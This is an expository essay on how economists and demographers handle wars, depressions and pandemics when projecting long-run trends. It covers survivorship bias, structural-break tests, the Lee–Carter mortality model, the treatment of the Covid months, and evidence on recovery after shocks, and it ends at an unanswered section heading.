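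The defect applies only to events that would have destroyed the record or the people who kept it. Forecasters can learn from the world wars and the influenza of 1918 because the statistics include them. But the conditions a trend has survived do not, by definition, include any that would have ended it. A milder form of the bias affects economic history, because the countries with a century or more of continuous national accounts are mostly those whose states lasted that long.

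A forecaster can partly correct for survivorship bias by using records that would exist whether or not the observer had survived. A turkey could count the other birds that have been taken from the farm. Astronomers estimate how often large asteroids strike by using the Moon's craters, which would be there even if nobody on Earth had survived to count them. Nobody has such a record for a nuclear war between great powers or for a technology that no society has yet built.

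## How do forecasters treat wars, depressions and pandemics in the record?

Anyone who fits a trend to a long record has to decide how to treat the world wars, the Great Depression and the influenza of 1918. Treating 1918 like any other year lets one epidemic distort the estimate of how health normally improves, but deleting it gives a trend for a world without epidemics. Demographers and economists compromise by attaching a condition to the forecast, giving the event its own term in the equation, bending the trend at a known date, or leaving out the worst months. These choices can change both the central forecast and the width of the range around it. Forecasters have mostly worried about the central forecast, although the width often changes more.

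### The "no war" clause

The simplest compromise is to leave the figures alone and add a caveat to the text. In the version Kuznets described, the author assumes that the relatively peaceful conditions of the past will persist and warns that a war would invalidate the projection. Kuznets objected that this only appears to "transfer the responsibility to the user". People publish projections to tell others what is reasonably likely. An author could make any projection irrefutable by adding that it holds "if the future changes are like those in the past", but the projection would then be useless, because future changes are never exactly like past ones.

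Kuznets noticed that forecasters write "assuming no war", and not "assuming no plague of locusts", because they think a war might happen. His rule was therefore that the clause is justified only if the forecaster believes war is significantly less likely than continuity.

Whether a forecast can reasonably assume no major war depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. If the chance of a major war were 1% a year (an illustrative figure, since scholars disagree about the real one), the chance of at least one would be about 10% over ten years, 26% over thirty and 53% over seventy-five. The assumption would then be reasonable in a ten-year budget outlook, debatable in a thirty-year one, and indefensible in the seventy-five-year projections made by US Social Security actuaries.

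The main conditions in current official projections concern things other than wars and similar shocks. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares projections for the US Congress, and CBO (2026) describes its ten-year outlook as what would happen "if laws governing taxes and spending generally remained unchanged". Members of Congress need to know what will happen if they don't change the tax laws, and they can then measure each bill against that baseline. Assuming no war or pandemic is a different sort of condition, because legislation can't rule out such events.

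CBO has mentioned war when discussing uncertainty. CBO (2018) projected that federal debt would reach 152% of national output by 2048, then varied four factors: the share of people in the labour force, productivity growth, interest rates and the growth of health costs. When all four pushed debt in the same direction, it ranged from 85% to 248% of output. CBO noted that these figures did not address "the risk of an economic depression or a major war or catastrophe". All three would probably raise debt, because spending rises while revenue falls, so leaving them out both narrows the range and shifts it downwards. America's previous record debt, 106% of output in 1946, was mostly the cost of the Second World War. In 2018 CBO expected debt to approach 100% of output towards the end of the 2020s, but Covid-19 pushed it to that level in 2020.

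The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) comes closest to a clause about great shocks in its remark that actual values "will exhibit fluctuations or cyclical patterns, as in the past". The Trustees give three sets of assumptions, and in all of them death rates fall smoothly between 2025 and 2100, by 0.25%, 0.73% or 1.28% a year. Fast-falling death rates raise a pension scheme's costs, because people draw benefits for longer. A pandemic that mainly killed the old would lower those costs, so leaving one out is cautious about benefit costs. Leaving out a depression is optimistic, because a depression would cut the payroll taxes that finance the scheme.

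The UN's demographers come closest to stating Kuznets's own assumption. In the methodology of the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), they write that their fertility projections reflect "an implicit assumption that the conditions facilitating fertility decline will persist". They add that fertility might fall faster if girls' schooling and family planning spread more quickly than before, or more slowly if those conditions deteriorated. This is more useful than stating the assumption alone, because readers can see which conditions matter and which way each would move the projection.

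Kuznets also complained that economists borrow population projections from demographers when it is unclear what those projections assume about peace or war. An economist who borrows one may therefore take on an assumption that conflicts with the economist's own. Today such assumptions pass through more steps. CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) explains that the agency's population projections underlie both its economic forecast and its budget baseline, so their assumptions about epidemics affect the figures for output and debt.

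### A term of its own

A forecaster can build the condition into the equation, instead of stating it in the text, by adding a *dummy variable*, which equals 1 in the year of the event and 0 in every other year. The best-known example in demography is Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter's *Modeling and Forecasting U.S. Mortality* (1992), whose method is still widely used. UN demographers use versions of the method to fill gaps in national death records and to extend those records back to 1950 or forward to 2023.

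Lee and Carter began by reducing the death rates at every age to a single index:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)·k(t) + error

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, a(x) is the usual level for that age, and k(t) measures how heavy mortality is in the country as a whole. The number b(x) measures how strongly each age responds when k changes. Lee and Carter estimated the age pattern from the years 1933 to 1987 and carried k back to 1900. They found that k had fallen at a roughly constant pace, much more steadily than life expectancy had risen, so they could forecast death rates at every age by extending one series:

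k(t) = k(t−1) − 0.365 + 5.24·flu(t) + e(t)

Each year the index starts from its previous value, falls by 0.365, and moves up or down by a random amount e, typically about 0.65. A flu term adds 5.24 in 1918 and subtracts the same amount in 1919. Without the subtraction, the epidemic's toll would stay in the index permanently, because each year starts from the last. The rise of 5.24 means that the influenza temporarily undid about fourteen years of ordinary progress.

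The flu term does not change the trend, because the index begins and ends at the same values with or without the epidemic and so falls by an average of 0.365 a year in both cases. But without the term, the typical yearly error would be about 1.0 instead of 0.65, and the forecast ranges would be more than 50% wider. Lee and Carter forecast that American life expectancy would reach about 86 in 2065, with a 95% range from roughly 80 to 90. They set flu(t) to zero in every future year, so this range excludes anything like 1918. In effect they assume no pandemic, but a reader is less likely to notice the assumption because it is written as algebra.

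Leaving out the 1918 influenza epidemic hardly affects the centre of the forecast. Lee and Carter's ninety years of data contained one such epidemic. If one came every ninety years, it would raise the average value of the mortality index k by 5.24 divided by 90, or about 0.06, which is roughly two months of ordinary progress. A pension fund can ignore a difference that small, but a hospital planner can't ignore an epidemic, because the deaths would all come within a year or so. The single index would be a poor guide for the planner anyway, since the 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults and an age pattern estimated from the years after 1933 does not reproduce that.

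The UN demographers apply the same idea to the whole world. They treat mortality as a background rate plus *crisis mortality*, the extra deaths from wars, famines, epidemics and natural disasters. To estimate past adult mortality in countries with poor records, they normally leave out any year in which crises killed at least five people per 1,000, fit the model to the remaining years, and then add the crisis deaths back. For this they compiled a catalogue of crises by country or territory and year, with about 7,300 entries covering about 41% of all country-years from 1950 to 2023. Most of the crises were small, such as floods and cyclones, but together they killed about 66 million people, mainly in wars, famines and the Covid-19 pandemic.

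The catalogue shows that crises are a normal part of the record, but its 66 million crisis deaths are less than 2% of all deaths in those years. Removing the crises and putting them back therefore has little effect on worldwide background rates, though it matters a great deal for a country such as Cambodia or Rwanda. The catalogue starts five years after the Second World War, and the crisis share would be much larger in a record that began in 1910.

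### Breaks with dates

A dummy variable that switches on and then off describes a temporary shock. Many economists thought that the Great Depression, which began in 1929, and the 1973 oil crisis had moved the trend itself, so they needed another method. The question had become pressing after *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series* (1982), by Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser, examined fourteen long American series, including output, employment, prices and wages. For all but unemployment, they could not rule out that the series had no fixed trend line to return to.

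The test concerns the gap e(t) between a series and its trend line. Suppose that

e(t) = ρ·e(t−1) + u(t)

where u(t) is the new disturbance in year t. If ρ is 0.8, a fifth of any gap closes each year, and after ten years only about 11% of it is left. If ρ is 1, nothing closes, and each disturbance changes the level of the series for good. Economists call the second case a *unit root*. The difference matters for long forecasts. If the yearly disturbances have a standard deviation of 2%, a thirty-year forecast has a standard deviation of about 3.3% when ρ is 0.8 and about 11% when ρ is 1.

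Pierre Perron argued in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989) that if a trend had broken once, the usual test could not distinguish a series that returns to its trend from one that does not. For example, a series might always return to its line, but the line might have dropped after 1929 to a lower parallel path. A statistician who fits one straight line to the whole period will find the series above it for decades, then below it for decades. The series will seem never to return to a trend, even though it returned promptly to one path before the break and to another afterwards.

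Perron therefore put the break into the trend. For most of the Nelson and Plosser series he used a level shift after 1929:

ln x(t) = a + θ·D(t) + g·t + e(t)

D(t) is 0 up to 1929 and 1 in every later year, so θ measures the size of the permanent drop. For quarterly American output since the Second World War, he used a change in slope instead, with growth slowing after the first quarter of 1973. For real wages and share prices, he allowed both the level and the slope to change after 1929. With these breaks, he rejected the unit root for eleven of the fourteen series, including unemployment, and for postwar output too, so most American economic series now looked stable around a trend that had broken once.

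Perron argued that the crash and the oil shock were rare events from outside the process, not ordinary disturbances of the kind u(t) represents, so he moved them from the noise into the trend. But a forecaster who extends the last piece of his trend gets the narrow range only by assuming that no third such event will come. If these breaks occur about once in sixty years, the chance of at least one during a thirty-year forecast is about 40%.

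The main objection was that Perron treated 1929 and 1973 as if he had chosen them without looking at the figures, yet economists remember those years because output fell or slowed. A statistician who searches a long series for the most convincing break will often find a good one by chance. Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, instead ran the test for every possible break date, kept the date that gave the strongest evidence against a unit root, and compared the test statistic with a threshold that allowed for the search. For a level shift, the statistic has to fall below about −3.8 if the date is known in advance, and below −4.8 if it is found by searching.

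Perron had rejected Nelson and Plosser's conclusion for ten series. At the new threshold, six of those rejections held. The rejections failed for real output per head, the general price level for output, the money stock and real wages, as did a separate rejection for postwar quarterly output. When Zivot and Andrews then adjusted the thresholds for the short records, only three of the ten rejections held, those for real output, output in current dollars and industrial production.

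The search picked 1929 by itself for most of the series, so it did not discredit that date, but it did weaken the claim that the series return to their trend line once the break is allowed for. The test used in the search also has a defect, which Junsoo Lee and Mark Strazicich describe in *Break Point Estimation and Spurious Rejections with Endogenous Unit Root Tests* (2001). The test tries to reject the hypothesis that a series has a unit root and no break. It can reject that hypothesis for a series that has both a unit root and a large break, and a statistician may then wrongly conclude that the series is stable around a trend. A century of data with one depression in it does not settle whether economies regain their old paths, and answering that question needs evidence from many countries.

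### The pandemic months

Covid-19 forced almost every forecaster to decide at the same time how to treat an extreme shock. American unemployment rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April, while in an ordinary month it changes by perhaps 0.15 percentage points. Standard methods fit a model by minimizing the sum of squared errors, so a change about seventy times the usual size counts as much as 4,800 ordinary months, or four hundred years of data, and could determine the estimates by itself.

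In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR during a Pandemic* (2021), Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song took the simplest approach, leaving a few extreme months out of the data used to estimate their model. The model, which they had built years earlier and otherwise left unchanged, was a *vector autoregression*, in which each of several economic series depends on the recent values of all of them. Its forecasts for the second quarter of 2020 were poor, but later ones were about as good as the median of a survey of professional forecasters. Schorfheide and Song recommended dropping the months as an alternative to elaborate modelling of outliers.

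In an ordinary regression, leaving a month out of the data has the same effect on the other estimates as adding a dummy variable for that month. The dummy variable is a term that applies only to that month, so it absorbs the month's whole departure from the model.

Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri kept the months in *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020* (2022). They assumed that the relations between the series stayed the same and that the disturbances temporarily became much larger. The method goes as follows:

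1. Multiply the usual size of the disturbances by a factor s, which is 1 in every month before March 2020.
2. Estimate separate values of s for March, April and May 2020 from the data.
3. Let s shrink back towards 1 at a steady rate in the months that follow, and estimate that rate too.

A month with a large s gets very little weight, so the estimated relations between the series are much the same as when such months are dropped. Lenza and Primiceri accepted that dropping them may be good enough for estimating these relations, but objected that it "vastly underestimates uncertainty" in a forecast made during the pandemic, when more large disturbances were likely.

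The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Schorfheide and Song were mainly comparing central forecasts, where the missing months did little harm, while Lenza and Primiceri were concerned with ranges. But in Lenza and Primiceri's method the extra uncertainty fades as s returns to 1. A forecaster who uses it several years after the pandemic gets a range nearly as narrow as if 2020 had never happened, because the method models the aftermath of one shock and assigns no probability to another. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2022), by Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark, Massimiliano Marcellino and Elmar Mertens, instead gives every month some probability of being an outlier. That allows for future outliers as well as past ones, but only of a size and frequency that forecasters assume or estimate from the record.

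Official demographers have generally left the pandemic out, but they disagree about when it ended.

| Projection | What the demographers estimate | Years they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| UN Population Division | Gains in life expectancy, all countries | 2020 and 2021 |
| Social Security Trustees | Trends in American death rates from 2009 to 2024 | 2020 to 2023 |
| CBO | Trends in American death rates | Everything after 2019 |

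CBO assumes that the death rate in each age group will change until 2028 at about the pace of 2010 to 2019, when drug overdoses and suicides were slowing progress. After that it returns to the average pace of 1950 to 2019. In Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026), life expectancy likewise recovers from its low in 2021 and "resumes its long-run upward trend". All these forecasters treat Covid-19 as a shock with a recovery. That looks right for mortality so far, but they assumed it when they chose which years to use and did not test it with a model.

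The choice of years can change a forecast even when the method stays the same. In 2026 the Social Security Trustees projected slightly higher death rates than they had a year earlier, mainly because they updated the years in their regressions. They also exclude shocks other than the pandemic. Their long-run figure for temporary and unlawfully present immigrants, 1.2 million arrivals a year, rests on an average since 1999 that omits the low years of the 2007–09 recession and the slow recovery. Recessions are ordinary and will happen again, so unless immigrants later make up the shortfall, an average that excludes recessions is too high as a forecast of the average year.

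Fewer permanent immigrants arrived from 2020 to 2022, and the Trustees treat the extra arrivals in 2023, 2024 and 2025 as the missing immigrants coming late. This is a better way to handle a shock than deleting it from the record, because the forecaster has to say what happened to the loss.

### Two bad years in a hundred

A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a country has a hundred years of growth figures in log points, where 1 point is about 1% and yearly figures can be added to give growth over several years. In ninety-eight of the years, growth averaged 2 points with a standard deviation of 2. In the other two, output fell by 20 points. A forecaster wants to predict output growth over the next thirty years.

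The calculation assumes that years are independent, so a bad year doesn't change the chance that the next one will be bad, and no special recovery follows. The thirty-year total then has an average 30 times the one-year average, and a standard deviation about 5.5 times (the square root of 30) the one-year standard deviation.

- With the two bad years removed, the forecast is 30 × 2 = 60 points, with a standard deviation of 5.5 × 2, or about 11.
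- With them kept, average growth is (98 × 2 − 2 × 20)/100 = 1.56, which gives about 47 points. The yearly standard deviation rises from 2 to about 3.7, and over thirty years it comes to about 20.

Sixty points means that output grows by about 82%, and forty-seven means about 60%. The ranges differ more. With the bad years removed, the chance that the country will be poorer in thirty years than it is today is about one in 46 million. It rises to about 2% if each future year has a 2% chance of being bad.

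If the chance of a bad year is 2% a year, there is a 55% chance that none occurs in the thirty years, and growth is then around 60 points. There is a 33% chance of exactly one, and growth is then around 38. The average over all possible cases is 47, which falls between the two most likely outcomes. A forecaster who can give only one number can defend 60 as the most likely or 47 as the average, depending on what the reader needs it for. Publishing 60 with a standard deviation of 11 is defensible only if the forecast also states that it assumes "no year like those two". By Kuznets's rule that assumption is weak here, because there is a 45% chance of at least one such year.

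Keeping the bad years has its own weakness, which is that two observations supply about 70% of the variance. If the century had happened to contain one such year, or three, the forecast would look quite different:

| Bad years in the century | Average growth | Thirty-year forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 60 | 11 |
| One | 1.78 | 53 | 16 |
| Two | 1.56 | 47 | 20 |
| Three | 1.34 | 40 | 23 |

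The uncertainty of the forecast also depends on whether the two bad years were independent. If they came together, as the worst years of the Depression did, the record contains one disaster of 40 points rather than two of 20. Treating it as a single once-a-century event leaves the thirty-year forecast at about 47 but raises the standard deviation to about 26.

If output falls by 20 points in one year and rises by 24 in the next, it returns exactly to its old path. The average over all hundred years is then 2 points a year, and the forecaster could have left the data alone. Deleting the slump but keeping the rebound raises the average to 2.22 and the forecast to 67 points, which is too high. A forecaster who removes a shock therefore has to remove its recovery too, which is a good reason for the Trustees to leave out four years of Covid-19 and not only the two worst.

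## Do economies and technologies return to trend after a great shock?

Leaving a war or a depression out of the data does no harm to a long forecast if the damage disappears within a few years, but if the damage lasts, the forecast stays too high. In the example of the two bad years, the difference was thirteen points of growth over three decades. Economists who have studied past shocks have found three different results, sometimes after the same kind of shock.

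Financial crises around the end of the twentieth century produced all three outcomes. Turkey eventually returned to its old trend after its crisis of 2000. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 returned to their old growth rates but did not make up the lost output, so they stayed on a lower path. Thailand after 1997 kept growing more slowly than before and fell further behind its old trend each year. A new rate or path can also be better than the old one. Mexico recovered quickly from its 1994 crisis and then overtook its earlier trend.

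Each result makes different forecasts wrong. If the economy returns to its old path, forecasts for the next few years are wrong, but a thirty-year forecast made before the shock still holds. A forecaster working at the bottom of the slump is most at risk, because they may start the trend line from that year and get every later figure too low. If the economy resumes its old growth rate on a lower path, a forecast of the growth rate is still right, but forecasts of amounts, such as tax revenue or income per person, stay wrong permanently. A government that owes 100% of a year's output will owe about 118% if output settles 15% below its old path, even if it borrows nothing more. If the growth rate itself changes, a five-year budget is hardly affected, but the error becomes large over the decades that a public pension scheme has to cover.

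### Defeated countries and bombed cities

In 1977 the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler extended countries' growth from before each world war and compared the result with their actual output. Winners and neutral countries stayed fairly close to their pre-war trends. Defeated countries fell far below theirs, but then grew so fast that they regained them within fifteen to twenty years. Organski and Kugler called this the *phoenix factor*. Their sample consisted mainly of industrial powers, and any trend that includes the 1930s is lower because of the Depression, which makes it easier to regain. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013) covers the most severe international and civil wars since 1920. All the countries that fought in them made up their population losses or did better, but economic recovery varied, with the most developed countries rising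 "like a phoenix".

A more precise test comes from the bombing of Japan. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, studied 303 Japanese cities. American bombers had attacked 66 of them, and in the median target they destroyed about half of the built-up area. About 80% of the cities in the sample came through virtually untouched, so Davis and Weinstein could compare cities that had suffered very different amounts of damage. They measured each city's share of the national population and wrote its logarithm as

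s(t) = Ω + ε(t), with ε(t+1) = ρ·ε(t) + ν(t+1)

where Ω is the city's usual size, ε its current gap from that size, and ν a new disturbance. This has the same form as the unit root test described earlier, and again ρ = 1 means that shocks never fade. In an ordinary economic series nobody can see the disturbances directly, so estimates of ρ are very imprecise. Here the researchers had records of them, in the form of deaths and destroyed buildings per head.

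Davis and Weinstein used those records to isolate the part of each city's growth between 1940 and 1947 that came from the bombing, then measured how far growth after 1947 reversed it. The coefficient would be 0 if none of the loss came back and −1 if all of it did. By 1960 it was −1.05. When they allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical city was back in its old place within about twenty years. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.16, so it is consistent with cities regaining anywhere from about 70% of the loss to considerably more than they had lost.

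Government reconstruction spending explains little of this. It accounted for less than one percentage point of the 55% to 96% population growth in the four worst-hit cities, Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, from 1947 to 1960. Returning refugees explain more, since deaths averaged only about 1% of the population in the cities that had any. But they cannot explain Hiroshima, which returned to its pre-war growth trend only a little more slowly than other cities, even though the bomb immediately killed about a fifth of its residents. According to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, activity within Hiroshima returned to its pre-war layout within five years, although the bomb had levelled the centre and spared the outskirts. In a follow-up on 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically recovered even the particular industries they had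 before.

These results are about the relative size of cities. If bombing had permanently shrunk every Japanese city by the same proportion, each city's share would have stayed the same and the regressions would have shown no loss. The study is therefore poor evidence that national output recovers. It is good evidence for the narrower claim that destroying buildings leaves in place the reasons people settled somewhere, such as a harbour, a plain or a position between other cities. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a review of such studies, reports that bombed cities in West Germany regained their populations much as Japan's did, while those in East Germany, which also had a new border and a new economic system after 1945, followed a different course.

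### Why destroyed capital comes back

Economists have a theory of why a country might recover from bombing. Charles Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, uses the standard equation for output, which in simplified form is

Y = A · K^α · H^(1−α)

where K is physical capital such as factories and roads, H is the work people do, weighted by their skills, and A stands for knowledge and anything else that affects productivity. The exponent α is about a third. If a war destroys half the capital and nothing else, output falls by 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 21%. Capital is now scarce, so each new machine adds more output than it did before the war, and a smaller stock needs less spending on repairs. A country that keeps saving the same share of its income will therefore grow faster than usual until it has restored the old ratio of capital to output.

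How long the return to trend takes depends on population growth, technical progress and the rate at which capital wears out. If these are 1%, 2% and 5% a year, about 5% of the remaining gap closes each year, so half of it closes in thirteen years and output is still nearly 5% below trend after thirty. The defeated powers recovered faster than that, so something else must have helped, such as higher saving or better techniques in the new factories.

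The theory also depends on A surviving the war. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, attributes living standards to the total number of ideas ever discovered, and points out that any number of people can use an idea at once. A bomb can destroy a power station, but engineers elsewhere still know how to build one. Shocks that damage institutions, drive out skilled people or interrupt research do reduce A, and the rebuilding argument gives no reason to expect a quick recovery from them.

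### The American line

The most familiar example of a trend surviving a shock is Jones's chart of American income per person, which grew by a steady 2% a year, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. Income per person fell by nearly 20% in four years during the Great Depression, and Jones finds it remarkable that so severe a fall was temporary. By 1939 income was passing its previous peak.

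An economy can pass its previous peak and still be below trend. Ten years of growth at 2% would have carried income 22% above its 1929 peak, so income in 1939 was still about 18% below that trend. The gap closed in the following decade. Growth averaged 2.06% a year over the first half of the century, so income in 1950 was slightly above a 2% line drawn from 1900.

The trend line is also easier to see now than it was at the time. Jones gives growth rates for several periods, measured mostly between business-cycle peaks to avoid distortion from booms and slumps. These rates show how three forecasters would have done if each had extended the average growth of the preceding decades to 2007.

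| Forecast made in | Record used | Growth in the record | Actual growth to 2007 | Forecast for 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 1870–1929 | 1.76% | 2.23% | 30% too low |
| 1950 | 1900–1950 | 2.06% | 2.16% | 5% too low |
| 1973 | 1950–1973 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 21% too high |

The forecaster of 1929 would have been much too pessimistic about 2007, even though the worst depression in American history was about to begin. The most accurate of the three forecasts uses a record that includes the Depression and both world wars. The most overoptimistic one uses the quietest record, which supports Kuznets's preference for measuring trends over eventful periods, though three cases from one country are not much evidence. Jones warns against concluding that growth has sped up, because it was fast until 1973, slow until 1995, fast again for a few years and then slow.

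Growth can slow without a shock. In his 2023 paper, Jones put productivity growth in American private business at 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.6% afterwards, and no war or depression marks the change. He thought that projecting 2% growth had "worked out very well historically" but saw reasons to be careful. He estimated that only about 15% of American growth since the 1950s has come from population growth, and the rest from changes that must eventually stop, such as longer schooling and a rising share of income spent on research. Past recoveries from shocks do not rule out that kind of slowdown.

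### Losses that last

The United States may be a fortunate example, because no foreign army fought over its factories in this period. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) used more than a hundred years of consumer spending in 24 countries to estimate how much of the damage from disasters was permanent. Its model allowed a disaster to unfold over several years. The working-paper version estimated that consumption reaches its lowest point after six years on average, about 30% below its peak, and that roughly half of the drop is later reversed.

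A lasting loss of 15% equals about eight years of growth at 2%. It throws off a thirty-year forecast as much as overestimating the growth rate by half a percentage point. On this evidence, the economy regains part of the loss after the average disaster and then continues on a lower path, which combines two of the three results. In the model, a reward for the risk of disaster accounts for a sizable part of the extra return that shares pay over safe assets, but a substantially smaller part than in simpler models.

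Economies seem to recover less fully from financial crises. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) examined a large set of rich, emerging and poor countries and found that output losses from financial crises, and from some kinds of political crisis, were very persistent, with no significant rebound after financial crises. The economist Chris Blattman, summarising the paper's graphs on a blog, noted that output was still well down ten years after a currency crisis, and that the loss was about three times as large when a banking crisis happened at the same time.

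Cerra and Saxena regressed each year's growth on the growth and crises of the previous few years, then ran the equation forward to trace the effect of a crisis. Nothing in such an equation pulls output back towards a trend, and a recovery that came eight years later would barely show up in the results. *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* warns that results from this usual method depend heavily on getting the form of the equation right. Using data from 99 countries between 1974 and 2001, it instead compares output before a crisis directly with output one year later, two years later and so on, estimating each horizon separately. It found a loss of around 10% after the average banking crisis, with little sign of recovery, so Cerra and Saxena's main finding held up. Cecchetti, Kohler and Upper (2009) also found that many systemic banking crises had lowered output for a long time. Even where growth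 was faster after the crisis than before, countries took years to make up the loss.

These comparisons can't show how much of the loss was real. Cerra and Saxena found strong evidence of excessive optimism about growth before financial crises. If a credit boom has pushed output 4% above a sustainable level, then about 4 points of a 10% shortfall against the old trend reflect the end of the boom, though a forecaster who extended that trend is still wrong by the full 10%.

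Cerra and Saxena reported a partial rebound after civil wars, but Mueller (2012), in *Growth Dynamics*, a published comment on their paper, showed that the way they had coded civil wars misrepresented the effect. With correct coding, the average civil war reduces a country's output by 18%, more than any other crisis in the study. The effect varies widely, however. Bove, Elia and Smith compared countries at civil war with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen because it resembled the country before the war. In a large number of countries they found no effect on growth, or even a positive one.

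The largest recent study, *The price of war* by Federle, Meier and colleagues, also covers wars between states and uses 150 years of data for more than sixty countries. A large interstate war fought on a country's own territory typically cut its output by 30% and added 15 percentage points to inflation, and countries close to the fighting lost output whether or not they took part. In the later, published version, which includes civil wars, a war of average intensity lowers output in the country where it takes place by almost 10% relative to the pre-war trend. Productivity there drops sharply along with the capital stock, which weakens the rebuilding argument, because that argument explains only how capital recovers. However, economic trouble can help start a civil war, in which case some of the output would have been lost even without the war.

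### Computing through wars and slumps

Technologies might be less vulnerable than economies, because knowledge is hard to destroy. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has long argued that the amount of computing a fixed sum buys has grown exponentially for more than a century, through two world wars and the Depression. If so, forecasters could ignore great shocks when they project the cost of computing.

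In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved by between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times since calculation by hand, depending on the standard used. He also found "a major break in the trend around World War II". In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he estimated that efficiency had improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, or about 2.3% a year, and that computer power then grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Performance doubles about every thirty years at the first rate and about every nineteen months at the second.

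An observer in 1940 who extended the previous century's trend would have expected computing performance to rise about fourfold by 2001, but it rose about 400 billion-fold. In a 2002 version of the paper, Nordhaus averaged growth over the whole twentieth century and got 30% to 35% a year, a rate that fits neither the period before the war nor the period after it. Kurzweil's account allows the growth rate to rise gradually, but this rise was sudden.

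AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, which republishes Nordhaus's data, warns that the figures seem to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude. If every figure were wrong by the same factor, the line would move up or down but keep its slope, so the break would remain. The break would disappear only if the errors were far larger for early machines than for late ones.

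So the war did affect computing. The modern trend began around the time of the war, when governments were paying for electronic machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. This is the third result, a new growth rate, and in this case the new rate was higher. A forecaster who had given the war years a dummy variable would have removed the most informative part of the record.

The claim is better supported for the years since 1940, which include the wars in Korea and Vietnam, the oil shocks and several recessions, although the average of 55% may not have held in every decade. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) counted new types of chip and cloud computing and found that the cost of computation had kept falling rapidly. The fall slowed only from the mid-2010s, so the financial crisis of 2008 did not interrupt it, and no great shock explains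 the slowdown.

### Factories at war

Whether a shock can move a technology's cost trend depends on what produces the trend. One view is that costs fall with the calendar, because science advances and useful ideas arrive from other industries whatever any one factory does. Another is that costs fall with experience, by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The two can be combined:

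ln c(t) = a − μ·t − w·ln Z(t)

Here c is the cost of a unit, Z is the total number made so far, μ is the yearly rate at which costs fall with time alone, and w is the strength of the effect of experience. If production grows steadily, ln Z rises by a constant g each year, and costs fall at a rate of μ + w·g. Nobody can tell from those data how much of the fall is μ and how much is w·g. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because rising production can lower costs, but falling costs can also raise production by leading people to buy more.

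Data on American military production in the Second World War avoid both difficulties. According to a talk abstract from Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, the armed forces ordered weapons because of the war, not because weapons had become cheap. Production also rose and then fell, which separates the effect of experience from that of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used an unusually large dataset on this production and found that both effects were important and roughly equal in size.

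On that evidence, about half of a typical cost trend would continue through a shock, and the other half would speed up or slow down with production. This may somewhat overstate the independent effect of time, because the estimated time effect also includes whatever factories learned from one another during the war.

However, extra production experience need not change the trend permanently. Suppose the total number of units ever made normally grows by 20% a year, and each doubling cuts the cost by 10%. A war then suddenly raises the total eightfold. That is three doublings, so the product becomes 27% cheaper than it would have been. If production then returns to its old path, the extra wartime units make up a smaller and smaller part of the growing total. After ten years the product is about 11% cheaper than on the old path, and after twenty years less than 3%. A slump that stops production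 for a year makes the product more expensive than on the old path, but this effect also fades. A shock changes the slope of the trend permanently only if it changes how fast production grows afterwards or how fast knowledge arrives from outside, and wartime computing may have done both.

### The countries missing from the data

Survivorship bias also affects most studies of recovery, because they can include only countries with figures from before and after the shock. Countries that collapse often stop collecting statistics. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, and the country had no proper national accounts for about two decades. Other countries disappear, as Austria-Hungary did in 1918 and South Vietnam in 1975. Historians usually reconstruct past output within present-day borders, so Austria's series continues after 1918 and shows a slump and a recovery, even though Austria-Hungary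 no longer existed.

Suppose ten countries each lose 30% of their output in a war. Seven recover half of the loss and keep publishing figures, while the other three fall to 50% below their old path and publish nothing. A researcher who studies only the seven will find an average lasting loss of 15%, which understates the 25.5% average for all ten.

Monteiro (2025), in *Discussion of "The Price of War"*, observed that most of what economists know about the cost of war comes from the Second World War or from Britain and the United States, and so leans towards rich countries. The 24 countries with a century of consumption data are also disproportionately rich, since few poor countries kept such records in 1900. Federle and colleagues reduced the bias by including more than sixty countries, but their data still exclude countries that have no figures.

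The bias matters less to someone projecting the income of Switzerland, who may reasonably compare it with similar rich countries that kept their institutions through past wars. This comparison assumes that the next shock will also leave institutions intact. If the forecaster is unsure of this, the countries that dropped out belong in the reference class too. Nobody measured their losses, so a fair estimate of a lasting loss is somewhat above the 15% that the better-documented disasters suggest.

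## Is the absence of great-power war since 1945 a trend or a lucky run?

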